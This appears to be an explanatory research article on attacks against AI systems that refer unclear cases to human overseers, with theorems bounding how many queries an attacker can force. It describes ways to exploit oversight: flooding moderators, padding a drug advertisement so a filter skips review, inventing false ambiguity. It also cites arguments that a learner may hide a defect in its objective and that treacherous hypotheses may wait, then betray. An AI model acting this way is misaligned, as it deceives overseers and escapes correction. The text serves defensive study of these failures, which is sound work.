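# Adversarial and manufactured ambiguity: attacks on AI systems that ask humans about unclear cases

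## How a system that asks about unclear cases works, and where it can be attacked

Some AI systems act alone when their instructions settle a case and ask a human when the instructions leave it open. A hospital's image classifier may read the clear-cut X-rays itself and pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist. A coding assistant may stop mid-task to check which of two files its user meant. Asking only about unclear cases saves human effort and keeps people in charge of the decisions that need judgment. But anyone who can make cases look unclear, or look clear, has some control over what the humans examine and decide. Attacks on this weakness are called adversarial ambiguity and manufactured ambiguity. They either exploit cases that really are unclear or make clear cases look unclear.

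The overseer is the human, or team of humans, who answers the system's questions. A query is a question the system asks the overseer about how to treat a case. A case is ambiguous when two or more readings of the instructions or training data are still plausible and give different verdicts on it. The query budget is the number of queries the overseer can answer carefully in a given time.

Systems that ask humans about unclear cases are already in use. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation at Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out the easily detectable material and human moderators screen the rest. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than its users interrupt it, according to a study by the company covered in The Decoder's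 *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The case for asking is strongest where some mistakes can't be undone. Most learning algorithms try out behaviours and keep the ones that work, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that this is safe only if no single mistake does too much harm. The paper proposes letting the system ask a designated supervisor for help.

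### The tank classifier

A well-known parable illustrates when a learner ought to ask. In the story, the US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that every Soviet tank had been photographed on a sunny day and every American tank on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell the story as a parable in their 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, taking it from a 1992 text by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. They add a similar anecdote from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had made microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days. A classifier there sorted the bugs very accurately by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which changed from day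 to day.

The network in the parable made no error on its data. "Tank type" and "brightness" both fit every photograph, so the photographs could not distinguish between them. That would take a picture the army never supplied, of either a Soviet tank under cloud or an American tank in sunshine. Taylor et al. would want a classifier to notice this gap and ask a human.

Inductive ambiguity identification is the problem of building systems that detect unclear cases automatically and ask the user only when necessary. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a working method. It first learns several different meanings that the labels could have, using unlabelled examples from the new setting, and then uses a few labels from that setting to choose among them.

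### The rules of "Knows What It Knows"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalized the idea of a learner that admits ignorance. Its framework, KWIK, can be described as a game.

1. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, that is, candidate rules. The environment secretly picks one of them as the true rule.
2. The environment presents a case. It may choose the most awkward case it can find.
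3. The learner works out what each plausible hypothesis (each rule that still fits everything it has seen) gives for that case. If they all agree to within a small tolerance ε, the learner answers.
4. If they disagree by more than ε, the learner outputs the symbol ⊥, meaning "I don't know". It then receives the label for the case and discards the hypotheses that the label refutes.
5. An answer that is off by more than ε loses the game. The learner must keep the chance of losing below a second tolerance, δ, and must also keep its total number of ⊥s under a fixed bound.

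In the tank example, the two hypotheses disagree about a bright picture of an American tank. "Tank type" gives American and "brightness" gives Soviet, so the learner outputs ⊥. The overseer labels the tank American, and the learner permanently discards "brightness".

A KWIK learner can work out some new cases without asking. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who must learn the cost of roads, where each road has three features and each feature has an unknown price. After one trip, the traveller knows that a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and that a road with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Subtracting gives a cost of 2 for a road with features [0, 1, 1], which the traveller has never used. The data don't determine the cost of a road with features [0, 0, 1]. A learner that guessed prices to fit the data could keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover the one that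 costs 12.

The framework makes two assumptions that matter for security. The first is that the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk, Jessica Taylor calls this one of the main problems with KWIK, because the real universe will not be among hypotheses small enough to fit in one's head. If the true rule is missing, all the remaining hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer, and the learner then gives that answer without asking. It may not discover the mistake later, because it sees labels only for the cases it asks about. Li and colleagues left the case where the true rule is missing as an open problem.

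The second assumption is that the overseer always answers correctly. The framework relaxes this a little by allowing random noise that favours neither side. The learner then cannot discard a hypothesis because of a single label, so one of the algorithms adds up each candidate's squared errors over many disputed cases before it drops any. This helps only if the overseer's errors cancel out, and the errors of an overseer who is tired or has been misled tend to go in the same direction. KWIK allows for an enemy who chooses the cases, but it gives no protection against one who can influence the answers or the set of hypotheses.

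### Abstention and learning to defer

Practical systems rarely follow the KWIK rules to the letter, and two neighbouring ideas describe them better.

Abstention (written ⊥) means declining to decide a case and passing it to the overseer or another fallback. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme in which a predictor produces an answer and a rejector decides whether to let it through.

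Learning to defer means training a system to send each case either to a model or to one of several experts. In the one-expert version that Mozannar and Sontag analyse, the best rule is to send a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

The two tests can give different results on the same case. Suppose a model is 70 percent sure of its reading of an X-ray. Under the older approach to abstention, with a fixed penalty of 0.1 for each rejection, it would need to be 90 percent sure, so it abstains. Under learning to defer, it passes the X-ray to a radiologist who is right 80 percent of the time on such images, but uses its own reading if the radiologist is right only 60 percent of the time. The second test therefore also depends on an estimate of human accuracy, which can be wrong or corrupted. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a penalty for each query,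 which depends on the case but does not rise with the number of cases already in the expert's queue.

### Four places to attack the loop

The incoming cases are the most exposed part of the system. Taylor and colleagues described in 2016 how the Soviets might learn of the army's classifier after it is deployed and start disguising their tanks, imperfectly, as American ones. The usual guarantees for active learning (methods in which a learner chooses which examples a human should label) depend on the cases in operation resembling those in training. The disguise breaks this assumption, "and the guarantees disappear". They compare this with spammers, who change their messages in response to filters. The problem does not apply to KWIK in the same way, because KWIK replaces the assumption of resemblance with two of its own. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies the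 problem directly, for learners that may abstain while an adversary inserts extra cases into an otherwise random stream.

The system next tests whether the case is ambiguous. A neural network that is confident about everything never triggers a query, and Taylor and colleagues describe neural networks as notoriously overconfident. A Bayesian classifier, which tracks uncertainty about its own parameters, could do better on the tanks, but only if it has a variable for how much the light matters. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) defines two attacks on the component that assigns cases. One alters an input so that the case goes to an unintended decision-maker. The other steers cases to a particular expert, which inflates that expert's workload and can bring unjustified financial gains.

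Current language models misjudge ambiguity even when nobody attacks them. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models often commit to one reading of an underspecified question and confidently give a wrong answer. With prompting alone, the models either asked for clarification on every question or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The literature review in *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one benchmark in which ten language models tended to ask too little, increasingly so as the conversation went on, and another in which agents made up missing details instead of asking for them. Some benchmarks now penalize needless questions as well as missed ones, including HiL-Bench, which is described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). These results don't directly measure how hard an attack would be, but an attacker who wants a model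 to stay silent, or to ask constantly, would be pushing it towards an error it already makes.

A third target is the choice and wording of the query. *Reliable prediction* warns that a learner searching for the most ambiguous question can produce "weird" questions instead of informative ones. In the tank case, a learner that had already settled on brightness as its rule might show the overseer a series of blank grey fields and ask which are tanks. Even though the overseer would answer truthfully, the learner would end up with a more precise version of the wrong rule.

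The information sent with a question also matters. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system with a third option, to defer to a human and attach the AI's guidance. This did better than ordinary deferral, the human alone or the AI alone. Honest guidance evidently helps, but the same channel could carry a misleading hint. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a related design in which the human always makes the decision and the system's policy controls only what the human sees. The human then has full formal authority, but its value in practice depends on what the policy selects.

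The last point of attack is the overseer's attention. Sun and colleagues note that a medical classifier with low specificity, which raises many false alarms, can increase clinicians' workload when it was meant to reduce it. Some methods limit the number of queries from the start. *Should I stay or should I show?* cites Learning to Ask, in which a model with a query budget asks a human when the extra information would reduce the expected error by enough. Such a budget protects the overseer from overload, but any query an attacker provokes may take the place of one that mattered.

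### Who the attacker might be

An outsider who supplies cases, such as a spammer, a seller or an enemy army, usually controls only the inputs. Those inputs may still affect the test for ambiguity and the overseer's attention.

The model's owner can change much more, including the threshold for asking, the wording of the questions, and the number of people who answer them. An owner might want fewer queries to save on wages, or a pretext for refusing certain customers. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proposes a cryptographic way to prohibit this kind of abuse.

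The attacker may also be the system itself. Taylor and colleagues argue that a learner aware of a defect in its objective has an incentive to hide it, because its programmers would otherwise fix the objective. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues that a system that carries out its users' instructions will, by default, expect more success when the instructions are easier. The attacker may also be only one hostile hypothesis inside an otherwise sound learner, one that fits all the data so far and chooses when to disagree.

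### One content filter, three attacks

Suppose a platform's staff train a filter on old posts to stop illegal sales of medicines. Every post they removed named a drug and offered it for sale, and every post they kept did neither. This record fits both the rule the staff intend, "remove posts that offer a drug for sale", and a broader rule, "remove posts that name a drug".

| New post | "Offers a drug for sale" | "Names a drug" |
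|---|---|---|
| A seller names a drug and gives a price | Remove | Remove |
| A patient asks about a named drug's side effects | Keep | Remove |
| A seller offers a drug in slang, without naming it | Remove | Keep |
| A cook shares a recipe | Keep | Keep |

The patient's question and the slang advertisement are ambiguous, and a good filter sends both to the overseer.

**Flooding** means causing so many queries that the query budget runs out. Suppose a seller has a thousand accounts post harmless questions about side effects. If the filter cannot learn from the answers until its next retraining, each post becomes a query, and the seller's slang advertisement waits behind them or gets a hasty review. A filter that followed the KWIK rules would resist this flood, because the first correct answer would rule out the hypothesis "names a drug" and the remaining posts would need no query. An attacker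 could flood such a learner only by exploiting a much richer set of hypotheses, and working out how many queries the attacker could force would then be a mathematical problem.

**Hidden ambiguity** is a truly ambiguous case that the system decides without asking, or presents as clear. Suppose the filter scores each post under both readings, from 0 (keep) to 1 (remove), and asks when the scores differ by more than 0.1. The slang advertisement scores 0.9 under the sale reading and 0.05 under the naming reading, so the filter asks. The seller then pads the advertisement with chatter about gardening until the first score falls to 0.12. The gap is now 0.07, so the filter publishes the post without asking. The post is still an offer of sale, so the filter's learned version of the sale reading is not the true rule, which violates KWIK's first assumption. The owner could also stop the filter from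 asking, with less effort, by raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, since the original advertisement's scores differ by only 0.85.

**False ambiguity** is a settled case that reaches the overseer as unclear. A seller names a drug, gives a price and adds the line "for educational purposes, not an offer". Both readings still give "remove", so a strict KWIK learner would remove the post without a query. A filter built on a language model may instead take the added line at face value and ask the overseer whether the post is educational. If the query quotes only that line, the overseer may well say yes. Flooding needs thousands of posts to delay the overseer's answers, but this attack needs only one because the attacker wants a wrong answer.

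The attacks can also reinforce each other. Suppose a tired moderator marks one patient's question "remove" during the flood. A learner that discards hypotheses on a single label then discards the sale reading, which was correct, and keeps "names a drug". With only one hypothesis left, it never asks again, so the moderators' queue stays empty while it removes every patient's question and publishes every slang advertisement.

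## Theorems on how many questions an adversary can force

A content filter that followed the KWIK rules was hard to flood because it had only two hypotheses. A learner with a richer set of hypotheses has more to ask about. Theorems in learning theory limit how many queries an attacker can force from such a learner just by choosing the cases it sees. These limits hold against every attacker who stays within the theorems' assumptions, so whether they protect a real overseer depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

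### The cost of never making a mistake

Let H be the learner's set of hypotheses and |H| its size. Li and colleagues prove that if H is finite and the overseer always answers correctly, a KWIK learner needs at most |H| − 1 queries. The learner asks only when two remaining hypotheses disagree about a case. They can't both be right, so the answer eliminates at least one of them. A correct answer never eliminates the true hypothesis, so after at most |H| − 1 queries it is the only one left.

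Their example is a bar with n regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 patrons there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 379 queries. A learner that memorized the result for each group might need over a million, because 20 people can form 2²⁰ groups.

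An attacker can often force a learner to reach the limit. Suppose a platform gives every post a risk score from 1 to 1,000, and its staff remove posts that score at or above some cutoff. The learner doesn't know the cutoff, which could be any whole number from 1 to 1,001, so there are 1,001 hypotheses. Suppose the true cutoff is 1,001, which no post can reach, so the correct label is always 0, or "keep".

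The attacker first sends a post that scores 1. Only the hypothesis "cutoff 1" would remove it, but a single disagreeing hypothesis is enough to make the case ambiguous, so the learner asks the overseer. The overseer answers "keep", and the learner discards that hypothesis. The attacker then sends a post that scores 2, which only "cutoff 2" among the remaining hypotheses would remove, and continues in this way, raising the score by 1 each time. By the end the overseer has answered 1,000 queries, which is |H| − 1.

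Now suppose the same 1,000 posts arrive in random order. If the first one scores 600, the answer "keep" eliminates every cutoff up to 600, and the learner can decide all lower-scoring posts without asking. It asks only when a post has the highest score so far. The first post always has the highest score so far, the second has it with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of queries is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 (the 1,000th harmonic number), or about 7.5.

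The posts, the rule and the overseer are the same in both cases, so the attacker's whole advantage comes from the order of the posts. A platform that can tolerate delays could remove most of this advantage by collecting posts in batches and shuffling them.

Shuffling doesn't help with every kind of rule. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, consider rules that give a positive label to exactly one string of n bits. Each negative answer eliminates only one string, so in the worst case the learner asks 2ⁿ − 1 times. For 20-bit strings that is more than a million queries, and an attacker who sends only negative strings can send them in any order. Li and colleagues report a similar problem for conjunctions, which are rules of the form "remove a post if it has all of these features". With n possible features, a learner that guesses makes at most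 n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries.

### What a few mistakes buy

The simplest alternative is to guess every time by majority vote among the plausible hypotheses. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of them. This "halving" limits a learner that starts with 1,001 hypotheses to nine mistakes (log₂ 1,001 is just under 10), with no queries. Against the attacker's rising sequence, the learner makes at most one mistake, because nearly all the remaining cutoffs predict "keep" until the last post, where they split evenly.

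Sayedi and colleagues analyze the case between these extremes, where the learner may ask and may also make up to k mistakes. They compare it to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg must try every floor in turn from the bottom, like a KWIK learner facing the rising sequence, but a second egg lets them skip floors.

When one mistake is permitted, their method has the learner go with the majority if fewer than √|H| hypotheses (about 32 in the example) disagree with it, and ask otherwise. Each query eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, so the learner can make only about 31 queries before its mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 hypotheses, which take about 30 more queries to sort out. Adjusting the threshold along the way lowers the total to about √(2|H|), or 45. With k mistakes, the limit is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) queries.

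| Mistakes allowed | Queries needed at worst, with 1,001 cutoffs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | About 45 |
| 2 | About 30 |
| 3 | About 22 |
| 9 | 0 |

Allowing a learner one mistake reduces the number of questions an adversary can force far more than allowing any further mistake does. The adversary can flood a KWIK learner with questions because the learner asks even when only one hypothesis in a thousand disagrees with the rest. A learner that may be wrong once can ignore a lone dissenting hypothesis. A content filter should nearly always accept one mistake in exchange for fewer questions, but a surgical robot can't, because that mistake may kill somebody.

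This model assumes that the learner receives the right label after every case, including those it decided alone. Even the filter may not meet this assumption. If it gets no feedback on the posts it wrongly published, it can't detect that it has used up its one allowed mistake.

### Inconsistent answers and missing rules

The limits rise quickly when the overseer's answers vary. Li and colleagues show this with a biased coin, where the learner must estimate the probability of heads to within ε and may fail with probability at most δ. Their bound is (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) queries, or 185 queries when ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. A borderline post that moderators remove on some days and keep on others behaves like the coin. An attacker who found such a post could send it repeatedly, and the learner would keep asking until it had a good estimate of how often moderators remove it.

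For linear rules, such as the road prices in the earlier example, a learner with n features needs only n queries if the answers are exact. With random noise, the bound is roughly n³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the bound by 16.

If the true rule is missing from H, Li and colleagues still require a KWIK learner to respect its query limit, but not to answer accurately. The limit protects the overseer from too many questions, but wrong answers can still harm the people affected by the decisions.

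Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, tried to fix this by allowing for cases where no hypothesis fits the world exactly. They found that learning can then become substantially slower, even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues write that even with linear hypotheses, the number of labels the user must provide may be exponential in the number of dimensions. If that number doubled with each dimension, a rule with 20 features would need about a million answers, compared with 20 when a hypothesis fits exactly.

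The owner might add hypotheses to H so that it is more likely to contain the true rule and the learner is less likely to be wrong without asking. But each added hypothesis raises the basic limit of |H| − 1, which gives an attacker more questions to force.

### When the attacker controls only part of the stream

KWIK allows an adversary to choose every case, which is too pessimistic for most platforms, where spammers add posts to a stream that comes mostly from ordinary users. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) introduced a model of this situation in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. It runs for T rounds, with one case in each.

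1. Before the start, the adversary fixes the true rule and a "clean" distribution, which is the source of ordinary cases.
2. In each round, the adversary decides whether to inject a case of its own choice. If it doesn't, the learner receives a random draw from the clean distribution. The adversary must decide before seeing that draw.
3. The learner answers 0, answers 1 or abstains. Nobody tells it whether the case was clean or injected.
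4. The learner then sees the correct label. The adversary can choose strange cases but can't falsify their labels.

In this model, a wrong answer on any case counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only if the case was clean rather than injected by the adversary.

The results depend on how flexible the set of hypotheses is. This is usually measured by the VC dimension, d, the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. Cutoff rules have d = 1 because they can label any single post "keep" or "remove", but given two posts with different scores, no cutoff removes the lower-scoring post and keeps the higher-scoring one.

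A low VC dimension is enough for learning from random cases, but not from cases that an adversary chooses. If scores can be any number between 0 and 1, an adversary can always pick the midpoint of the range where the cutoff might still lie. Whatever the learner guesses, some remaining cutoff makes the guess wrong, and the adversary can keep halving the range forever. The Littlestone dimension measures how long an adversary can keep forcing mistakes, and it is infinite for cutoffs on a continuous scale. Goel and colleagues asked whether letting the learner abstain could make a low VC dimension enough again.

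If the learner knows the clean distribution, their algorithm keeps the total error to the order of d² log T, however many cases the adversary injects. They conjectured that the number of mistakes could be reduced to d log T, and Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*.

Cutoffs are the simplest example. At any moment, the cutoffs that are still possible form a stretch of the scale, and the learner is unsure only about posts that score within it. While ordinary posts still land there fairly often, the learner guesses the label that, if correct, would leave the longer stretch, so a wrong guess shrinks the stretch by at least half. Eventually the stretch is so short that ordinary posts hardly ever land in it. The learner then abstains on any post that does, because it is probably an injection.

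For more complicated rules, Blanchard and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty with a single number. For each k from 0 to d, they take the probability that the plausible hypotheses could still label k fresh clean cases in every possible combination. They multiply each probability by β^k, where β is a setting the designer chooses, and add the results. The total starts below (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1. Each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter, so there can be at most d · log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes. The expected number of abstentions on clean cases is at most 2T/β. The earlier algorithm had an extra factor of d because it worked through the values of k one at a time, with a separate allowance of mistakes for each.

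With β = T, d = 1 and a million cases, the formulas give at most 48 mistakes and, on average, no more than two needless abstentions. These bounds hold even if the adversary watches the learner and adapts.

### When the learner doesn't know what is normal

A new platform may have no reliable picture of its ordinary traffic, so the learner has to form one from a history that includes the attacker's injections. Goel and colleagues managed this only for certain kinds of rule, including all those with d = 1. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension. The guarantee holds against an oblivious adversary, which fixes all its injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible rates against such an adversary.

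In the table, the bounds in the rows without a known distribution balance mistakes against clean abstentions. All entries omit constant factors, and the Yu and Blanchard row also omits logarithmic factors.

| Does the learner know the clean distribution? | Mistakes | Abstentions on clean cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | d² log T | d | Goel and colleagues |
| Yes | d log T | At most 2 | Blanchard and colleagues |
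| No, oblivious adversary | T^(3/4) | d² T^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |
| No, oblivious adversary | √(dT) | √(dT) | Blanchard and colleagues |

For a million cases and d = 1, T^(3/4) is about 31,600 and √T is 1,000. A designer who dislikes mistakes more than abstentions can choose a different balance. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, Blanchard and colleagues' learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions. They prove that no learner can beat this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

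Yu and Blanchard's own lower bound has explicit constants. There is a set of rules with d = 1 for which every learner faces some adversary that causes either at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected clean abstentions. Over a million cases, a learner that keeps its expected mistakes below one must therefore, against some adversary, have at least 15,625 expected needless abstentions on ordinary cases. Knowing the clean distribution would reduce the needless abstentions to two, with at most 48 mistakes. Trustworthy records of normal traffic from before an attack are therefore a defence, provided normal traffic hasn't changed since.

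Random arrival matters here, as it did in the example with 1,000 posts. Blanchard and colleagues point out that their guarantee against an oblivious adversary holds even if the adversary also picks the clean cases, as long as those cases arrive in random order.

Real spammers adjust to the filter, so they are seldom oblivious. Against adaptive adversaries with an unknown distribution, both 2026 papers give guarantees only for sets of hypotheses with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. These guarantees are weak at realistic sizes. For linear classifiers with p features and T cases, Blanchard and colleagues' limit on mistakes includes a term of p⁵ log⁵ T. With two features and a million cases, that term is about 16 million before any constant factor, more than the number of cases. Yu and Blanchard left open whether useful guarantees against adaptive adversaries exist for every set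 of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension.

### Who pays for an abstention

The rule that abstaining on an injected case carries no penalty suits some systems well. Blanchard and colleagues motivate it with speculative execution, in which a processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts work early. If it abstains, the processor waits for the answer, and no harm is done if a hostile program runs no faster than usual. Yu and Blanchard mention content moderation, where an abstention could trigger a conservative default. For example, a platform might hold back any post on which its filter abstains. Holding back the attacker's posts does almost no harm, and the bound on clean abstentions ensures that few honest users face delays.

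Goel and colleagues and Yu and Blanchard also give examples in which an abstention brings in a person, such as the driver of a self-driving car or a doctor reviewing a diagnosis, and in these cases the assumption fails. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts a day, 9,000 of them from an attacker, and its moderators can review 200. A filter that abstains on every injected post and one clean post has an abstention error of 1, which is excellent under the model, but it leaves the moderators with 9,001 posts to review.

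With cutoff rules, an attacker can make the learner abstain again and again. Once the uncertain range is too narrow for ordinary posts to fall in, the attacker sends a post that scores just inside it, then one slightly higher, and so on indefinitely, because the scale is continuous. The learner correctly abstains each time, so its recorded error never rises. The theorems limit how often a learner asks the overseer about ordinary cases, but they don't limit the overseer's total workload. If each abstention took a minute of human time, the workload from this kind of flooding could grow in direct proportion to the number of injected cases, and the free-abstention rule doesn't count that time.

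The models also differ from human oversight in when the learner sees the right label. In Goel and colleagues' model, the learner sees it after every case. Yu and Blanchard, as well as Blanchard and colleagues, study a "censored" version in which the learner sees the label only if it makes a prediction, not if it abstains. By contrast, a system that asks a human usually learns the answer only when it asks, not when it acts alone.

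Blanchard and colleagues get the same guarantee, up to a constant factor, in the censored version against an oblivious adversary. These learners can do without an overseer's answers by learning from their own mistakes, but somebody still has to notice the mistakes. A platform with a good appeals process might come close to this model, but if its filter wrongly publishes an advertisement for illegal medicines, neither the buyer nor the seller is likely to complain.

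### Asking for help when mistakes can't be undone

The work closest to real oversight is *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell. Their agent gets feedback only when it asks a mentor, who then shows it what the mentor would do in the current case. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, because the aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would.

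The score for each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent's overall score is the product of these probabilities. This is much stricter than keeping the average error low. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe on each step has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent has to shrink the total risk towards zero while asking less and less often.

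The agent can learn about one case from another only if the two are linked in some way. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that an action the mentor took safely in one case is probably safe in a similar case. Formally, using the mentor's answer to case x′ in case x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the cases and L is a constant. A padded advertisement very close to innocent gardening posts would break this assumption, because "keep" is correct for the posts but wrong for the advertisement.

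Their first theorem shows that local generalization does not, in general, protect an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero. In the worst case, an adversary can drive any such agent to near-certain catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The alternative is to keep asking at a steady rate forever. An adversary with no further restrictions can therefore choose between exhausting the overseer and causing a disaster.

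The positive theorem restricts the adversary in one of two ways. If the mentor's policy comes from a known set with finite Littlestone dimension, the adversary may choose every case exactly, and the agent's extra risk and query rate still go to zero. This covers the cutoffs on 1,000 points but not cutoffs on a continuous scale. If the set has only finite VC dimension, the same result requires the cases to be "σ-smooth". This means that the adversary chooses a distribution from which the case is drawn at random, and no region may have more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution.

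With σ = 0.1, the adversary can concentrate its posts no more tightly than on a tenth of the scale. Once the possible cutoffs occupy only a thousandth of the scale, at most 1 percent of posts can land among them, so the attack that sent one post after another into a tiny stretch no longer works. On a real platform, assuming smoothness means assuming a limit on how finely attackers can control what the system sees. That assumption is hard to defend for text, where anyone can edit a post one character at a time and resubmit it.

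*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to settings where actions can have irreversible effects. Its agent's query rate also falls to zero, given local generalization and standard online learning assumptions.

The total number of queries can grow without limit even as the query rate falls. If the total grew like √T, the overseer would answer about 1,000 queries over the first million cases and 10,000 over the first hundred million. The guarantee also doesn't control when the queries arrive. An attacker who acts early, while the agent is still learning, can force a large share of those queries in a single afternoon.

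## Hostile hypotheses inside the learner

An attacker who only chooses cases has to exploit existing disagreements among the learner's hypotheses. But a hypothesis can also be hostile itself, predicting the overseer's answers correctly for a long time and then making a prediction at a moment when acting on it would do damage. The case at that moment can be ordinary. Researchers also call these hypotheses "treacherous" or "malign".

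The content filter's records can't rule out hostile hypotheses. The rule "remove posts that offer a drug for sale, but from 1 March publish everything" fits every post before March as well as the intended rule does. A rich set of hypotheses, such as all computer programs up to some length, contains a huge number of rules like this. It may also contain programs complex enough to choose when to attack. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which Michael Cohen posted as michaelcohen (2021), started a long forum debate about such programs. One commenter, Rohin Shah, gave the example of a model that simulates an alien civilization. The aliens work out that they are in a simulation, predict well so that the learner keeps their model, and eventually betray the learner.

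This theory is about idealised learners, which keep a separate weight for every hypothesis they consider. Nobody trains large neural networks this way. The evidence consists of proofs, a toy simulation and informal arguments.

### An imitator that acts only on agreement

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that imitates a human demonstrator, who acts as the overseer, in a world that never resets after a mistake. Each hypothesis is a complete model of the demonstrator that assigns a probability to every action in every situation. The learner gives each model a prior weight and then repeats four steps.

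1. It ranks the models by their current weight and keeps the top ones. A model makes the cut if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The designer sets α to a small number.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It picks an action with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the demonstrator to act instead.
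4. If it asked, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability which that model gave to the demonstrator's action, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If it acted alone, the weights stay as they were.

Suppose the learner keeps two models. One gives "publish" a probability of 0.9 and "remove" 0.1, while the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability either model gives it, so it publishes with probability 0.2, removes with probability 0.1 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.7.

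Because the learner uses the lowest probability that any kept model gives an action, a single model can block an action by giving it a probability of 0. The true model does this for any action the demonstrator would never take, so the learner won't take that action on its own, however many hostile models give it a high probability. As long as the learner keeps the true model, hostile models can therefore force a query but can't force such an action.

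Cohen and colleagues tested a small version in simulation. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner had about half a million models of the agent. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The learner asked the agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit in any run. The simulation included mistaken models but no hostile ones, so it tests whether the learner saves the agent's time but doesn't show whether it withstands an attack.

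The proofs cover hostile models. If the true model has prior weight w, the learner keeps it forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, this bound is 99 percent.

The second result limits how often the learner asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A|(24/w + 12)/α³. Because this sum is finite, the learner must ask less and less often, although the total number of queries can still grow without limit.

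The third result is that if the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause some disaster within a fixed number of steps, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too. This assumes the world reacts to an action the same way whether the human or the machine took it. An attacker who can tell which of them is acting could break that assumption.

These guarantees are far too loose to use. With two actions and the values of w and α above, the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Over 1,000 steps, the formula for unlikely events gives a meaningful limit only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the disaster is below about 1 in 10^158,000,000. For the travel agency, if all the models started with equal weight, the query formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ queries, while the learner actually asked 487 times. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know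 whether a better bound exists.

### What waiting and disagreeing cost

A hostile model can wait without losing weight relative to the true model. While the two give the same probabilities, each query multiplies both weights by the same factor, so a long quiet period doesn't show that the hostile models are gone. When a hostile model finally recommends something the demonstrator would never do, the true model's veto triggers a query. If the hostile model gave no probability to what the demonstrator then does, that one query permanently reduces its weight to zero.

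Waiting becomes dangerous if α is too large. Suppose there are ten billion models with equal weight and α is 1/10,000. The learner then keeps only 10,000 of them, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If all the kept models are hostile and deviate together, they don't disagree, so the learner acts without asking. Setting α below one in ten billion would prevent this by keeping every model. Evan Hubinger raised a similar scenario in the forum debate, and Cohen replied that it can't happen if α is low enough. But to choose α, the designer has to know roughly how much weight the true model has, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on that.

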